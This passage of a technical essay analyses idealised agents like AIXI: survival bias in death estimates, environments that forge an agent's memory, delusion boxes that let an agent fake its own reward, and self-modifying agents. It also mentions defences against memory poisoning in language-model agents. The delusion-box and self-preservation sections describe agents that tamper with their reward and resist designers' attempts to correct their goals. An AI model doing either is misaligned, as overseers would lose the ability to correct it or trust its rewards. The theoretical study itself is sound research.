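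AIXI has to estimate the risk of death from its own history, which never includes its death. Its estimate correctly goes to zero in an environment with no risk (Theorem 9), but it also goes to zero in a dangerous environment, where zero is wrong.

The reason is that every risky environment $\mu$ has a safe twin, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which we get by dividing the probabilities at each step by their sum. If $\mu$ gives 0.6 to one screen and 0.3 to another, with 0.1 missing, the twin gives them 2/3 and 1/3. The two environments agree on the relative chances of the screens and disagree only about whether any screen will appear. Each time one does appear, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of $\mu$ against its twin by

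$$\frac{\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\mu_{\text{norm}}(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}=1-L_\mu(h_{<t}a_t),$$

which is the probability of surviving that step. This factor is never greater than 1, so the odds of the risky environment against its twin can fall or stay the same but never rise (Theorem 10). Only the agent's death could count in favour of the risky environment, and a dead agent cannot update. Martin and colleagues describe this as an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only survivors are around to collect the evidence.

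Suppose an agent considers two worlds equally likely. They are identical except that one is safe and the other has a 10 percent chance of killing the agent at each step.

| Steps survived | Probability of the dangerous world | Estimated risk of death at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 47.4% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 37.1% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 10.8% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

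After 20 steps, the agent assigns the dangerous world a probability of $0.9^{20}/(1+0.9^{20})$, or about 11 percent. If the agent is in that world, its risk of death at the next step is still 10 percent, roughly nine times its estimate.

The agent's reasoning is correct. If we put 1,000 such agents in each world, about 122 in the dangerous world and all 1,000 in the safe one will survive 20 steps. Of these 1,122 survivors, 11 percent are in the dangerous world, which matches the probability each survivor assigns to being there. The estimate is therefore right on average across the survivors, but the 122 in the dangerous world greatly underestimate their risk.

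A prior that favours the dangerous world only delays AIXI's shift towards the safe twin. If the safe twin's program is ten bits longer, AIXI starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the dangerous world. At a 10 percent risk of death per step, the safe twin becomes more probable after 66 steps of survival. At a risk of one in a million, this takes about seven million steps. Making death the simplest hypothesis would therefore not protect an agent from this effect, although Bensinger's objection in *The Problem with AIXI* was that death is never the simplest.

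Theorem 11 extends the result from a pair of hypotheses to AIXI's whole mixture. If $\mu$ is computable, its safe twin is too, so AIXI's hypothesis class contains the twin. The total expected squared difference between AIXI's predictions and the twin's is at most $\ln 2\cdot K(\mu_{\text{norm}})$, which is finite. AIXI's predictions along its actual history therefore converge to the twin's, and its estimated risk of death goes to zero. The proof relies on AIXI's particular prior, so it does not cover every Bayesian agent of this kind.

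The theorem holds "with probability 1" in the true environment, but this is a weaker guarantee than it seems. At a constant risk of 10 percent per step, the agent is certain to die eventually, so there is almost never an infinite history along which to take a limit. The same bound also holds if we weight histories as the safe twin does, as though the agent always survived. Read this way, the theorem is more useful because it shows that the longer the agent happens to survive, the closer its estimate gets to zero.

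### Actions that AIXI has not tried

These results apply only to the actions that AIXI takes. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent at the edge of a cliff, where one action is always safe and the other is a jump to certain death. If the agent never jumps, its experience can't distinguish this environment from one in which jumping is safe, because both predict the same observations. The agent can therefore go on believing that a jump would kill it. Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI learns it will live forever, but not necessarily that it would survive every action it could take.

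Theorem 11 partly answers a question the anvil argument left open, whether the right experience could push AIXI's expectation of death arbitrarily close to 1. Its estimate for an action can't stay high while it keeps taking that action and surviving. The theorem doesn't rule out an estimate arbitrarily close to 1 at a particular moment, or for an action that AIXI never takes.

Whether AIXI jumps off the cliff depends on its prior, although the cliff example assumes that it will not. As with the anvil, an agent that gets a reward of 1/2 per step by staying, and expects a jump to bring either death or 1 per step forever, stays if its probability of death, $q$, is greater than 1/2. If $q$ starts at 0.4, the agent jumps at once. If $q$ starts at 0.6 and the agent has only these two hypotheses, $q$ is still 0.6 after a million steps on the edge. The theorems therefore show that if AIXI starts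 with a high enough probability that an untried action is fatal, surviving without trying it does not lower that probability, but they do not show that AIXI is safe from the anvil.

### Whether missing probability really represents death

Theorem 5 shows that missing probability and a zero-reward death state have the same effect on an agent's choices. It does not show that AIXI will assign the missing probability to events that would destroy it. A program can stop printing for reasons unrelated to AIXI's destruction, and a program that models that destruction perfectly can keep printing black screens with zero reward. Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death.

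They propose treating it as ignorance instead. On this view, a program that stops printing has failed to make a prediction, and the world may well carry on. One response is to ignore that program and scale up the remaining predictions until they add up to one. Another is to consider every possible way of filling the gap and judge each policy by the worst of them. The perilous environment, with its original rewards of 1 and 2, shows how much the choice matters:

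| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of always pressing 1 | Value of always pressing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent dies and earns nothing more | 1 | 2/3 |
| The interaction continues with the lowest possible rewards | 1 | 4/3 |
| The agent scales up the remaining predictions | 1 | 2 |

Only the first treatment makes button 1 the better choice. In the second, the lowest possible reward is 1, so even the worst continuation gives the agent 1 per step.

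If the lowest possible reward is 0, the first two treatments always give the same values. Standard AIXI, with rewards from 0 to 1, therefore behaves the same whether we describe it as expecting to die or as assuming the worst about what it cannot predict. Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory and admit that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. Still, their objection seems to me mathematically right, since AIXI's definition allows the death interpretation but does not require it.

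Bensinger raised a related doubt in a comment on his own dialogue. He argued that a program that halts resembles a prediction that everything ends, not a description of a world that continues without AIXI. The difference would matter to an agent that cared about what happened after its death, but not to one that cared only about the rewards it receives.

### Damage that does not stop the percepts

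Even if missing probability is interpreted as the probability of death, it covers only faults that end the interaction. If a fault flips a stored score from 0 to 1, the agent still receives its next percept, so it has not died by Martin and colleagues' definition, and the missing probability at that step may be exactly zero. The same is true if a fault makes the agent's program choose the worst action instead of the best, since the percepts keep coming.

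Missing probability would not work as a model of memory corruption either. Suppose a designer set aside 1 percent of the probability at each step for corruption. The agent would expect no reward after a fault, when in reality it would keep acting on its mistaken record and earning whatever reward resulted. Each new percept would also multiply the odds of the hypothesis with faults, relative to an otherwise identical hypothesis without them, by 0.99. This would happen even at the step right after a fault, so an agent with a corrupted memory would become more confident that its memory was sound.

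*Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) starts from the fact that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, and the environment can modify that memory. A model of such damage has to distinguish what happened from what the agent has stored, but a semimeasure over percepts contains only one history.

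## An agent whose memory can be forged

To separate what happened from what the agent has stored, Orseau and Ring let the environment write the agent's memory. Instead of a single percept, their environment returns a whole record at each step, which becomes the agent's memory for the next step:

$$m_{t+1}=o_t.$$

Here $o_t$ is everything the environment sends at step $t$, and $m_{t+1}$ is the memory from which the agent chooses its next action. A reliable environment returns the old record with one new entry at the end. A faulty or hostile one can return a shorter record, a record with one symbol changed, or the history of an agent that never existed.

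Orseau and Ring call a memory *true* if, at every step, it has exactly as many entries as there have been steps and begins with the entire previous memory, unchanged. Any other memory is *counterfeit*. They assume that the environment can alter the agent's memory but not its program. They start with an agent that does not consider that its memory might be counterfeit and plans from $m_t$ just as AIXI plans from its history.

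### Checking the record against the policy

AIXI's policy is deterministic, so the same history always leads to the same action. One can therefore check a record by running the policy on the recorded observations, step by step, and comparing the actions it outputs with the recorded ones. If any differ, the record is counterfeit, because the agent would not have acted that way. This comparison is the whole proof of Theorem 1, which states that some records are provably counterfeit.

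The two-button game shows how a forgery can go undetected. In game A left always scored, and in game B a fair coin decided the score. The agent pressed left three times, and a fault later changed the second recorded score from 0 to 1. Running the policy on the altered record gives left, left, left, which matches the recorded presses. The real 0 had ruled out game A, but both buttons are equally good in game B, so the agent, which breaks ties in favour of left, kept pressing left.

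Now add a game C, with a prior weight of 1/16, in which left scores on the first press and only right scores after that. Once the agent has pressed left twice and scored 1 and then 0, game A is ruled out and games B and C have equal weights. Right will score with probability 3/4 and left with probability 1/4, so the agent presses right. If the fault then changes the stored 0 to a 1, the record contains two successful presses of left followed by a press of right. The policy would have stayed with left after two successes, so this record fails the test.

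If the same fault had occurred before the third press, the agent would have read two successes and pressed left, and the record would have passed the test. The test therefore catches an altered observation only when the agent has already acted on the original and would have acted differently on the altered version. A failed test also doesn't show which entry is false. In the example with game C, either the second score or the third action could be wrong.

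### Cutting the record and letting it regrow

One might hope that a long record of complicated behaviour would be too hard to forge. Theorem 2 rules this out with a simple construction that uses the gap in timing. The environment behaves honestly for $N$ steps, then cuts off the last $N/2$ entries, changes the final observation that remains, and starts again. With $N=4$, the record grows like this:

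| Steps taken | Entries before the cut | Entries after the cut | Forgeries so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 40 | 22 | 20 | 10 |

The record passes the test every time because the environment changes only the last observation, and the cut has removed every action that followed it. The agent chooses its next action after reading the changed version, so that action also fits the record. The number of forgeries grows in proportion to time, but the agent sees only a record that keeps getting longer.

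The environment can show the agent one observation, watch what it does for a few steps, then return it to its earlier state and try a different observation, much as a player reloads a saved game. If it undoes 20 of 40 steps, the environment has seen 40 of the agent's actions, but the agent's record contains only 20. Orseau and Ring remark that an environment can learn more from the agent in this way than the agent can detect.

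### A clock that the environment cannot change

An agent that could count its steps independently would notice the cut. Orseau and Ring next give the agent a trustworthy watch, so it immediately detects any record of the wrong length. To forge the record, the environment must now replace entries instead of removing them, and after each false observation it must write the actions that the agent would really have chosen. The environment cannot work out those actions in general, because it is a computer program and agents like AIXI are uncomputable. Whether the forgery succeeds depends on whether the agent's behaviour eventually becomes predictable.

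A *prediction-seeking* agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it receives the observation it thought most likely, and 0 otherwise. Suppose one honest environment adds a 0 to the agent's record at every step and another adds a 1. In either environment, the agent makes a limited number of mistakes and then settles into behaviour that a program can reproduce. Let $T$ be a step by which this has happened in both. A third environment can imitate the first for $T$ steps and then, at every later step, swap the agent's record for the one it would have had in the other honest environment. The agent then remembers only 0s at one step and only 1s at the next, and both records have the right length and contain the right actions.

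To write these records, the forger needs the agent's actions in both environments. Its program can contain the finite list of actions up to step $T$ and calculate the later ones. Such a program exists, but nobody could find it by calculation, because finding $T$ and the list would require running an uncomputable agent.

Orseau and Ring extend the argument to an agent that maximises reward, such as AIXI. In some environments it eventually stops exploring, and its behaviour becomes predictable there too. Extra exploration would make it harder to predict, but to do well it must still spend a growing share of its steps collecting reward. The argument still holds if the forger can tell which steps those are. Encrypting the record would not help in general either, because the agent can write to its memory only through the environment, and in many environments it has no way to do so.

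A *knowledge-seeking* agent is harder to deceive. It gets more utility from less probable observations, so it chooses actions that eliminate as many hypotheses as possible. If a program could always predict the agent's next action, there could be two environments that respond identically to the predicted action and differently to some other action. The agent would never take the other action, so it would never find out which environment it was in. But Orseau had already proved that this agent eventually learns to tell such environments apart. So no program can predict it forever, and a forger that keeps rewriting its past will at some point record an action the agent would not have taken. Orseau and Ring conclude that an environment can make only finitely many forgeries that pass the test.

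This conclusion has some gaps. It relies on a convergence proof for agents whose memory nobody can alter. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that a forger might not need to predict anything if it could change the existing record into another that still fits the policy. Swapping all the 0s and 1s would not work, because the agent's first action is always the same, but they do not rule out subtler transformations. In 2013 Orseau told Muehlhauser, in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that this early knowledge-seeking agent works only in deterministic environments. It can mistake noise for information, and might watch a detuned television forever.

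| Result | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | Some records are provably counterfeit | Proved |
| Theorem 2 | Without a clock, undetected forgeries can grow in proportion to time | Proved |
| Statement 1 | With a clock, some environment can forge a prediction-seeker's record infinitely often | Argued |
| Statement 2 | With a clock, some environment can forge a reward-maximiser's record infinitely often | Argued |
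| Statement 3 | With a clock, no environment can forge a knowledge-seeker's record infinitely often without failing the test | Argued, with a gap |

Even if Statement 3 is true, it sets no upper limit on the number of forgeries. "Finitely many" could mean none or a billion, and the agent cannot tell whether the last one has already happened.

### Keeping a small part of memory safe

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) gives the most direct reply to these results. Hibbard thinks the situation of an agent whose whole memory may have changed "seems hopeless", and considers it more realistic to assume that a small part of the memory is secure. The agent can keep a secret key there and use it to calculate a short tag (a message authentication code) for everything it stores elsewhere. Without the key, the environment cannot produce the correct tag for an altered record. The agent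 would then have good reason to protect the secure part.

A tag would expose the flipped score at once, even though the flip changed none of the agent's actions. It would also stop a forger from inventing a lifetime of 1s. But tags alone would not stop the cutting in Theorem 2, because an environment could restore an old record with its old tag, which is still valid, and then continue with a different observation. The secure memory also needs a counter, which amounts to the trustworthy watch. With a key and a counter, the agent can detect most tampering, but it has to trust the key, the counter and the calculation that compares the tags.

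Engineers of language-model agents have reached a similar design. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, check the safety steps recorded as complete in an agent's writable memory against a separate log that only trusted code can write to. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) argues that protecting such memories depends less on detecting false entries than on preventing untrusted sources from gaining the authority of trusted ones.

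### When acting at random beats every fixed rule

So far the agent's memory has been a list of actions and observations. In Theorem 3, the memory can be anything, and the environment controls it. The theorem describes an environment in which every deterministic agent that maximises reward does worse than one that picks its actions at random.

In this example, an agent has two actions, left and right, and two memory states, "lost" and "won". After each of the first two steps, the environment gives no reward and sets the agent's memory to "lost". It also records which action the agent took at step 2. From step 3 onward, if the agent takes the other action, the environment gives a reward of 1 and sets the memory to "won". If the agent repeats its action from step 2, the environment gives a reward of 0 and sets the memory to "lost".

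A deterministic agent has the same memory at step 3 as at step 2, so it takes the same action. It gets nothing, its memory reads "lost" again, and this repeats at every later step. An agent that flips a fair coin repeats its action from step 2 only half the time, so it averages 1/2 per step.

For a general number of actions $|A|$, Orseau and Ring give the random agent's average reward as $1/|A|$, and Hibbard repeats this figure. It does not fit their construction. The environment pays for every action except one, so an agent that chooses uniformly at random earns

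$$1-\frac{1}{|A|}.$$

The two formulas agree only when there are two actions. With ten actions, the random agent averages 0.9 per step, while the printed formula gives 0.1. The correction strengthens the theorem, because the advantage of acting at random approaches the maximum possible reward as the number of actions grows, instead of shrinking towards zero.

In the two-action case, an agent can do better than a fair coin by pressing right 99 percent of the time when its memory reads "lost" and always pressing left when it reads "won". It almost certainly pressed right at step 2, so left is the rewarded action. Sooner or later it presses left by chance, its memory changes to "won", and it presses left from then on. Its long-run average reward is about 0.995. If it presses left less often when its memory reads "lost", the average gets even closer to 1, but if it never does, the average drops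 to 0.

The deterministic agent cannot tell step 3 from step 2. If it had a clock outside its memory, it could press left at step 2 and right at every later step, and earn 1 each time without any randomness. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994), which Orseau and Ring cite as a precedent, gives a simpler example of this problem, with two states that look identical to the agent. Action A earns $R$ in one state and moves the agent to the other, where action B earns $R$ and moves it back. The wrong action loses $R$ and leaves the agent where it is. An agent without memory that always takes the same action earns $R$ at most once and then loses $R$ at every step, while one that flips a coin breaks even on average. Alternating A and B would earn $R$ at almost every step, but the agent would have to remember its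 last action or the time.

Game theorists have studied this kind of forgetting for decades under the name *imperfect recall*. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out that a single agent with perfect recall never has a strict reason to randomise, whereas a forgetful agent may. The extreme case is *absentmindedness*, in which the agent cannot tell whether it has faced the same decision before. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give an example with up to three identical decisions, each a choice between continuing and leaving. Leaving at the third decision is worth 10, continuing all three times is worth 1, and leaving earlier is worth nothing. If the agent continues with probability $x$ each time, its expected payoff is

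$$x^3+10x^2(1-x).$$

Always continuing gives 1 and always leaving gives 0. The best policy is to continue with probability 20/27, which gives about 1.83.

Hibbard compares Theorem 3 to matching pennies, a game in which a predictable player loses to an opponent who can predict. This helps explain why randomness can be useful, but the environment in Theorem 3 can operate without predicting anything. It only has to record one action and keep returning the agent to the state in which it took that action. The forgetful agent of game theory also has one advantage over Orseau and Ring's agent. It knows the structure of the game, including what it will forget, while an agent with a forgeable memory has to work that out from the memory itself.

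### An agent that knows its memory may be false

Orseau and Ring finally consider an agent that takes into account that its memory may be forged, which AIXI cannot do. Theorem 3 means that the agent's policy must be allowed to include chance, so the policy gives each action a probability that depends on the current memory $m$. The agent also cannot know the current time step, because a record with 20 entries might come from step 20, from step 40 after ten cuts, or from step 1 in an environment that starts the agent with false memories.

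The best policy can still be defined from the outside as the one with the highest average discounted utility over all environments. Orseau and Ring give this definition but find it uninformative, since an agent with memory $m$ cannot use it to work out how probable $m$ was or which environment probably produced it. When the agent tries to work this out for itself, it runs into a regress.

Suppose the agent's memory is $m$ and it is considering pressing left. To value that action, it has to predict what it will do at the next step, with some new memory $m'$. At that step it will have forgotten $m$ and will have to infer how it came to have $m'$. That inference depends on which memories might have come before $m'$ and what the agent would have done with each of them. One of those memories is $m$, and the agent is still deciding what to do with $m$. AIXI avoids this problem because it knows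 its past exactly and only has to reason forward.

The calculation is easier for a passive observer that takes no actions. Orseau and Ring define the probability of finding oneself with memory $m$, at some unknown time, as

$$\rho^*(m)=\sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t:\,q_t=m}\gamma_t.$$

The outer sum runs over environments $q$, each with its prior weight $w_q$. The inner sum adds the discounts $\gamma_t$ for the steps $t$ at which $q$ gives the observer the memory $m$. $\Gamma$ is the sum of all the discounts. An environment that always produces $m$ gives $m$ a probability of 1. One that runs through all possible memories without repetition, and reaches $m$ at step $T$, gives it a probability of $\gamma_T/\Gamma$. The discount is necessary because some environments produce $m$ infinitely often, and the total would be infinite if all steps had the same positive weight.

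To include actions, Orseau and Ring average over every sequence of actions the agent could have taken, under any policy:

$$\rho^*(m)=\sum_q w_q\sum_t\frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma}\cdot\frac{n_{q,t}(m)}{|A|^t}.$$

There are $|A|^t$ possible action sequences of length $t$, and $n_{q,t}(m)$ is the number of them after which environment $q$ gives the agent memory $m$. The fraction is the probability of ending up with $m$ at step $t$ if all the earlier actions had been chosen uniformly at random. The agent therefore no longer has to know what it would have done with its earlier memories, which stops the regress. Dividing one environment's term by $\rho^*(m)$ also gives the agent's probability that it is in that environment.

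The drawback of this formula is that the agent ignores what it knows about its own policy. The test in Theorem 1 compares recorded actions with the actions the agent would have taken, but this formula treats all action sequences as equally likely. The agent therefore has no reason to suspect a record in which it behaves completely out of character. Orseau and Ring ask how an agent with a random policy could check its history, and leave the question open. A later version of AIXI recomputes its past actions instead.

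### Copycat, static and print-ones

Orseau and Ring apply the formula to three simple environments with two actions, 0 and 1. In the *copycat* environment, the agent's memory is the exact list of its past actions. In the *static* environment, the memory is always the same string $m$, so it carries no information about the agent's past. In the *print-ones* environment, the memory after $t$ steps is a string of $t$ ones, which gives the agent an accurate clock.

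Suppose the memory has 20 symbols and the discount is $\gamma_t=1/(t(t+1))$, which sums to 1 over all steps and equals 1/420 at step 20. Let the copycat and print-ones programs each be 10 bits long. The static program needs 10 bits plus a description of the string it prints. That description takes 20 bits for a random string and, say, 5 bits for twenty ones.

| Environment | Contribution if the memory is random | Contribution if the memory is twenty ones |
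|---|---|---|
| Copycat | $2^{-10}\cdot2^{-20}/420$ | $2^{-10}\cdot2^{-20}/420$ |
| Static | $2^{-30}$ | $2^{-15}$ |
| Print-ones | 0 | $2^{-10}/420$ |

Copycat produces a given string of 20 symbols only at step 20 and only after one specific action sequence out of $2^{20}$, and these two conditions account for its two penalties. The static environment produces its string at every step, whatever the actions, so its contribution equals its prior weight. Print-ones always produces twenty ones at step 20 and cannot produce a random string.

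If the memory is random, static is 420 times as probable as copycat. If the memory is twenty ones and the only possible environments are static, print-ones and copycat, their probabilities are about 93 percent, 7 percent and one in 15 million, respectively. So an agent that has pressed 1 twenty times, and whose memory is accurate, is almost certain that its memory is not a record of its actions.

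A longer record makes this worse. If the agent presses 1 forty times and the static program needs one more bit, the odds favoring static over copycat rise from about 14 million to one to about 28 trillion to one. These odds come almost entirely from treating the agent's past actions as random. If the agent could take into account that its policy always presses 1, copycat would be exactly as probable as print-ones. Ending the regress by treating past actions as random therefore creates a large doubt that the agent's knowledge of its own policy would have removed.

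### Whether the formula limits the doubt

The formula does turn the agent's doubt into an ordinary number. The probabilities of all possible memories add up to no more than one, and the agent can compare environments and act. But how much it doubts its memory depends heavily on how the designer chooses to discount time. For a memory of twenty ones, the odds between static and print-ones are the odds between a memory that contains no information about time and one that shows the time exactly:

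| How the formula weights the steps | Odds of static against print-ones |
|---|---|
| $\gamma_t=2^{-t}$ | 32,768 to 1 |
| $\gamma_t=1/(t(t+1))$ | 13 to 1 |
| $\gamma_t=2^{-K(t)}$ | about even |
| Only the first appearance of each memory, with no discount | 1 to 32 |

Orseau and Ring mention the last two options. The discount $2^{-K(t)}$ favours step numbers with short descriptions, such as a million, and comes as close as possible to treating all steps equally. They say copycat has nearly as much weight as a complex environment with this discount, but their formulas support this only for print-ones, because the penalty for random actions still applies to copycat. Counting only first appearances would remove the need for a discount, but they doubt it would reflect how probable a memory really is.

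Any discount also makes the agent believe it is probably near the beginning of its life. With $\gamma_t=1/(t(t+1))$, an agent that is sure it lives in the static environment assigns probability 1/2 to this being its first step. It assigns the same probability after a million steps, because its memory has not changed. No experience can correct this belief, since the agent can learn only through that memory.

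Hibbard draws a similar conclusion about agents that rely on logical proof. An agent has to assume some probability that its memory is reliable even to find correlations between its actions and observations, and he considers any such assumption arbitrary. Orseau and Ring think the problem may be intractable and their formula may be the best hope for it. They also suspect that there is no canonical way to assign these probabilities. This seems right, because replacing one discount with another can change the odds by a factor that grows with the length of the record. AIXI's prior also depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, but that choice changes the odds by at most a fixed factor, which evidence can often outweigh.

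### Using the environment as memory

Later researchers have mostly treated memory in the environment as a resource. For example, a person who folds down the corner of a page does not have to remember the page number. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) formalise this idea by defining an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, one can drop at least one observation from it without losing information about what comes next.

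They also trained simple learning agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid, with and without a visible path, and did not tell them to use the path as memory. Agents that could see the shortest path and had 16 adjustable weights per action collected more reward than agents with 64 weights and no path. Some agents needed less internal capacity even when the path led towards the goal and then veered off.

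An agent may come to depend on such traces without its designers noticing. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) recommends a test in which the analyst changes the suspected traces mid-run and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes with them. If it does, the agent keeps part of its memory where anything else in the environment can rewrite it.

The theorem about artifacts assumes they are completely reliable. If a stranger can also fold down the corners of pages, a folded corner no longer guarantees that the reader has been there, and the theorem does not apply. Martin, Mince and colleagues defer the case of traces that provide only partial information to future work. An agent that relied on such traces would need to estimate how often they mislead, and if it stored that estimate in the same environment, the environment could alter the estimate too.

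## Agents whose program and processor belong to the environment

In the forgeable-memory model, the environment can rewrite an agent's memory but not its program. A year earlier, the same two researchers had made the program vulnerable in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011). There, the agent's code is part of the environment, which can read and overwrite it at every step, but a separate machine that is infinitely fast and never wrong still runs the code.

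At each step the agent sends out an action along with a proposed next version of its code. The environment returns an observation $o$ and the code $c$ that will actually run next, which may differ from the proposal. The agent values an action $a$ after history $h$ as

$$v(h,a)=\sum_{o,c}\rho(o,c\mid ha)\,\big[w\,u(h')+v(h',c(h'))\big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the agent's belief about the environment, $h'$ is the history after this step, $u$ is the utility of that history and $w$ is the weight of the step. The new element is $c(h')$, the action that the returned code would choose. This agent's look-ahead assumes that action at every later step, whereas AIXI's assumes the best action. If there is a one in ten chance that lightning will replace the code with a program that always presses left, the agent expects a one in ten chance that it will press left from then on. AIXI could only imitate the effect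 of this fault, because it cannot represent a change to its own code.

### The survival agent

Ring and Orseau use this model to define a *survival agent*, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. Exploring helps the agent to some extent, because it can avoid dangers better once it knows about them, but in some environments it will permanently stop exploring.

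In the paper's example, action 1 leaves the agent's code alone, and action 0 deletes the code for one step, and then the environment restores it. The agent loses one step of utility each time it takes action 0. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never tries action 0 again. If action 0 later became harmless, or became the only way to learn about some greater danger, the agent would not find out.

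An agent that seeks reward can end up behaving exactly the same way. Ring and Orseau give it a *delusion box*, a device that lets the agent alter its observations before they reach it. The reward is part of the observation, so the agent can set it to the maximum of 1. They calculate that an agent whose code is safe starts using the box no later than when the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without the box. For an average reward of 1/2, the threshold is 2/3.

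An agent that can give itself full reward forever can lose that reward only by losing the code that operates the box. Ring and Orseau make this precise for a special case in which the environment can replace the agent's code with only one other program, a "simpleton" that repeats a single action and sets the box to output 0. The box can also alter the reward without hiding any information about the real world, so the agent still sees threats coming. Under these conditions, an optimal agent that knows its environment receives a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact. It therefore has the same utility function as the survival agent and behaves the same way.

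Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to behave similarly in the long run, but they do not prove it. They call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments". This result depends heavily on what the simpleton does. If the simpleton left the box set to 1, the reward would no longer depend on the code, so the agent would have no reason to defend it.

The agent could even give up its code for a large enough reward. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a thought experiment in which an agent can earn more than it could any other way if it makes itself unable to do anything afterwards except a default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts. If it was mistaken about the offer, it gets very little and can no longer do anything about it.

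The knowledge-seeking agent is an exception here, as it was with forged memories. It gains nothing from observations it has written itself, so it does not keep using the delusion box. It still needs to protect its code, because a simpleton would learn nothing, but intact code alone does not satisfy it. A prediction-seeking agent can use the box to feed itself perfectly predictable observations, but it then sees nothing of the world and cannot notice what threatens its code.

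All these agents can predict that their program will be overwritten, but they make the prediction with a program that is still sound. Suppose a fault replaces the code with a copy that has one wrong line. The environment returns the code with each observation, so the history will include the altered code. But the altered copy is now the program that reads the history, and whether it recognises the fault depends on which line is wrong.

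### Rewrites that the agent does and does not foresee

An agent can also damage its own code. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study agents whose every action may install a new policy or a new utility function. They count a Mars rover as modifying itself if it drives into a rock and damages its computer. Whether an agent avoids such a rock depends on which policy it assumes will choose its later actions:

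$$Q^{\text{ignorant}}(ha)=\mathbb E\big[u(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big],\qquad Q^{\text{realistic}}(ha)=\mathbb E\big[u(h')+\gamma V^{\pi_{\text{next}}}(h')\big].$$

$Q$ is the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$, and $V$ is the value of following the policy in its superscript from then on. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. An *ignorant* agent assumes that its current policy $\pi$ will choose its later actions, even if the action it is considering would replace that policy. A *realistic* agent uses $\pi_{\text{next}}$, the policy that the action would install. Both judge the future by their current utility function. Everitt and colleagues also define a *hedonistic* agent, which judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.

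They illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers that, because of a bug, a certain command changes its utility function to one that always returns 1. Suppose that good play earns an average reward of 0.6 per move, careless play earns 0.1, and $\gamma=0.9$. The agent can make its next move and rewrite its utility function in the same step. After that it plays carelessly, because every move seems equally good.

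| Agent | Value of leaving the code alone | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

Good play forever is worth $0.6/(1-0.9)=6$. The ignorant agent expects good play whether or not it makes the rewrite, so it is indifferent and may make the rewrite by accident. The hedonistic agent expects the rewrite to yield a utility of 1 per move, worth 10 in total, so it makes the rewrite on purpose. Only the realistic agent correctly predicts that after the rewrite it would make one more good move and then play badly, which is worth $0.6+0.9\times0.1/(1-0.9)=1.5$.

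Everitt and colleagues remark that agents built on a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant in this sense. AIXI is one such agent. By the definition used here, an ignorant agent's accidental rewrite is close to corruption, because the agent chose the action without accounting for its effect on the code.

Their main theorem is that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The proof goes step by step. If the agent installed a successor that would act worse after some possible percept, keeping the old policy would have had a higher value, because the agent gives every percept a positive probability. The agent's choice would therefore not have been optimal.

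Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent never changes its utility function if it modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases its expected value. Everitt and colleagues drop this condition and show that an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily still makes only harmless changes.

The theorem assumes that the agent already knows what each action will do to its code, and that nobody else can change that code. It also covers only histories that the agent's own actions produce. A successor may act badly after a history that its predecessor would never have brought about. This normally doesn't matter because such a history never comes up, but a memory fault could present the agent with one, and the theorem guarantees nothing in that case.

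A realistic agent can also be too good at preserving itself. It resists its designers if they try to correct a badly chosen utility function. If its design requires it to explore at random or to revise its goals as it learns, it may rewrite itself to stop, since both lower its expected utility by its current standards.

### Two games for a robot that runs AIXI*tl*

Sometimes an agent can succeed only by changing its code. MIRI, an AI safety research institute, released a toy world called Botworld for studying agents that modify themselves. Its robots move about a grid and carry their programs in memory registers, which other robots can inspect. Nate Soares, who created Botworld with Benja Fallenstein, used it for a game that a robot running AIXI*tl* cannot win.

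The player's robot starts with cargo worth \$1, and a trader in the next square has cargo worth \$100. The game lasts five steps, just long enough to swap the cargo and carry the \$100 cargo home. The trader drops its cargo only if the player's robot has committed to dropping the \$1 cargo. The trader can't simulate a program as large as AIXI*tl*, so it reads the robot's first eight registers and looks for a short, fixed program that will obviously drop the cargo and do nothing else that turn.

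A small hand-written program wins easily. AIXI*tl* controls only its output register. It can order the robot to drop the cargo, but it can't put the commitment into the registers that the trader inspects, because they hold AIXI*tl*'s own program. Soares lets the robot play the game repeatedly and keep its memory, but the practice doesn't help.

In a variation involving the processor, two agents get 2 points each if they cooperate. One agent can work out how to exploit the other and get 3 points, leaving the other with 0, but the calculation is so long that it heats up the computer. The other agent watches the temperature and refuses to cooperate if it rises, in which case both get 1 point. An agent that understood this would stop calculating and get 2 points. AIXI*tl* gets only 1 because it searches through an enormous number of programs before every action and cannot choose not to.

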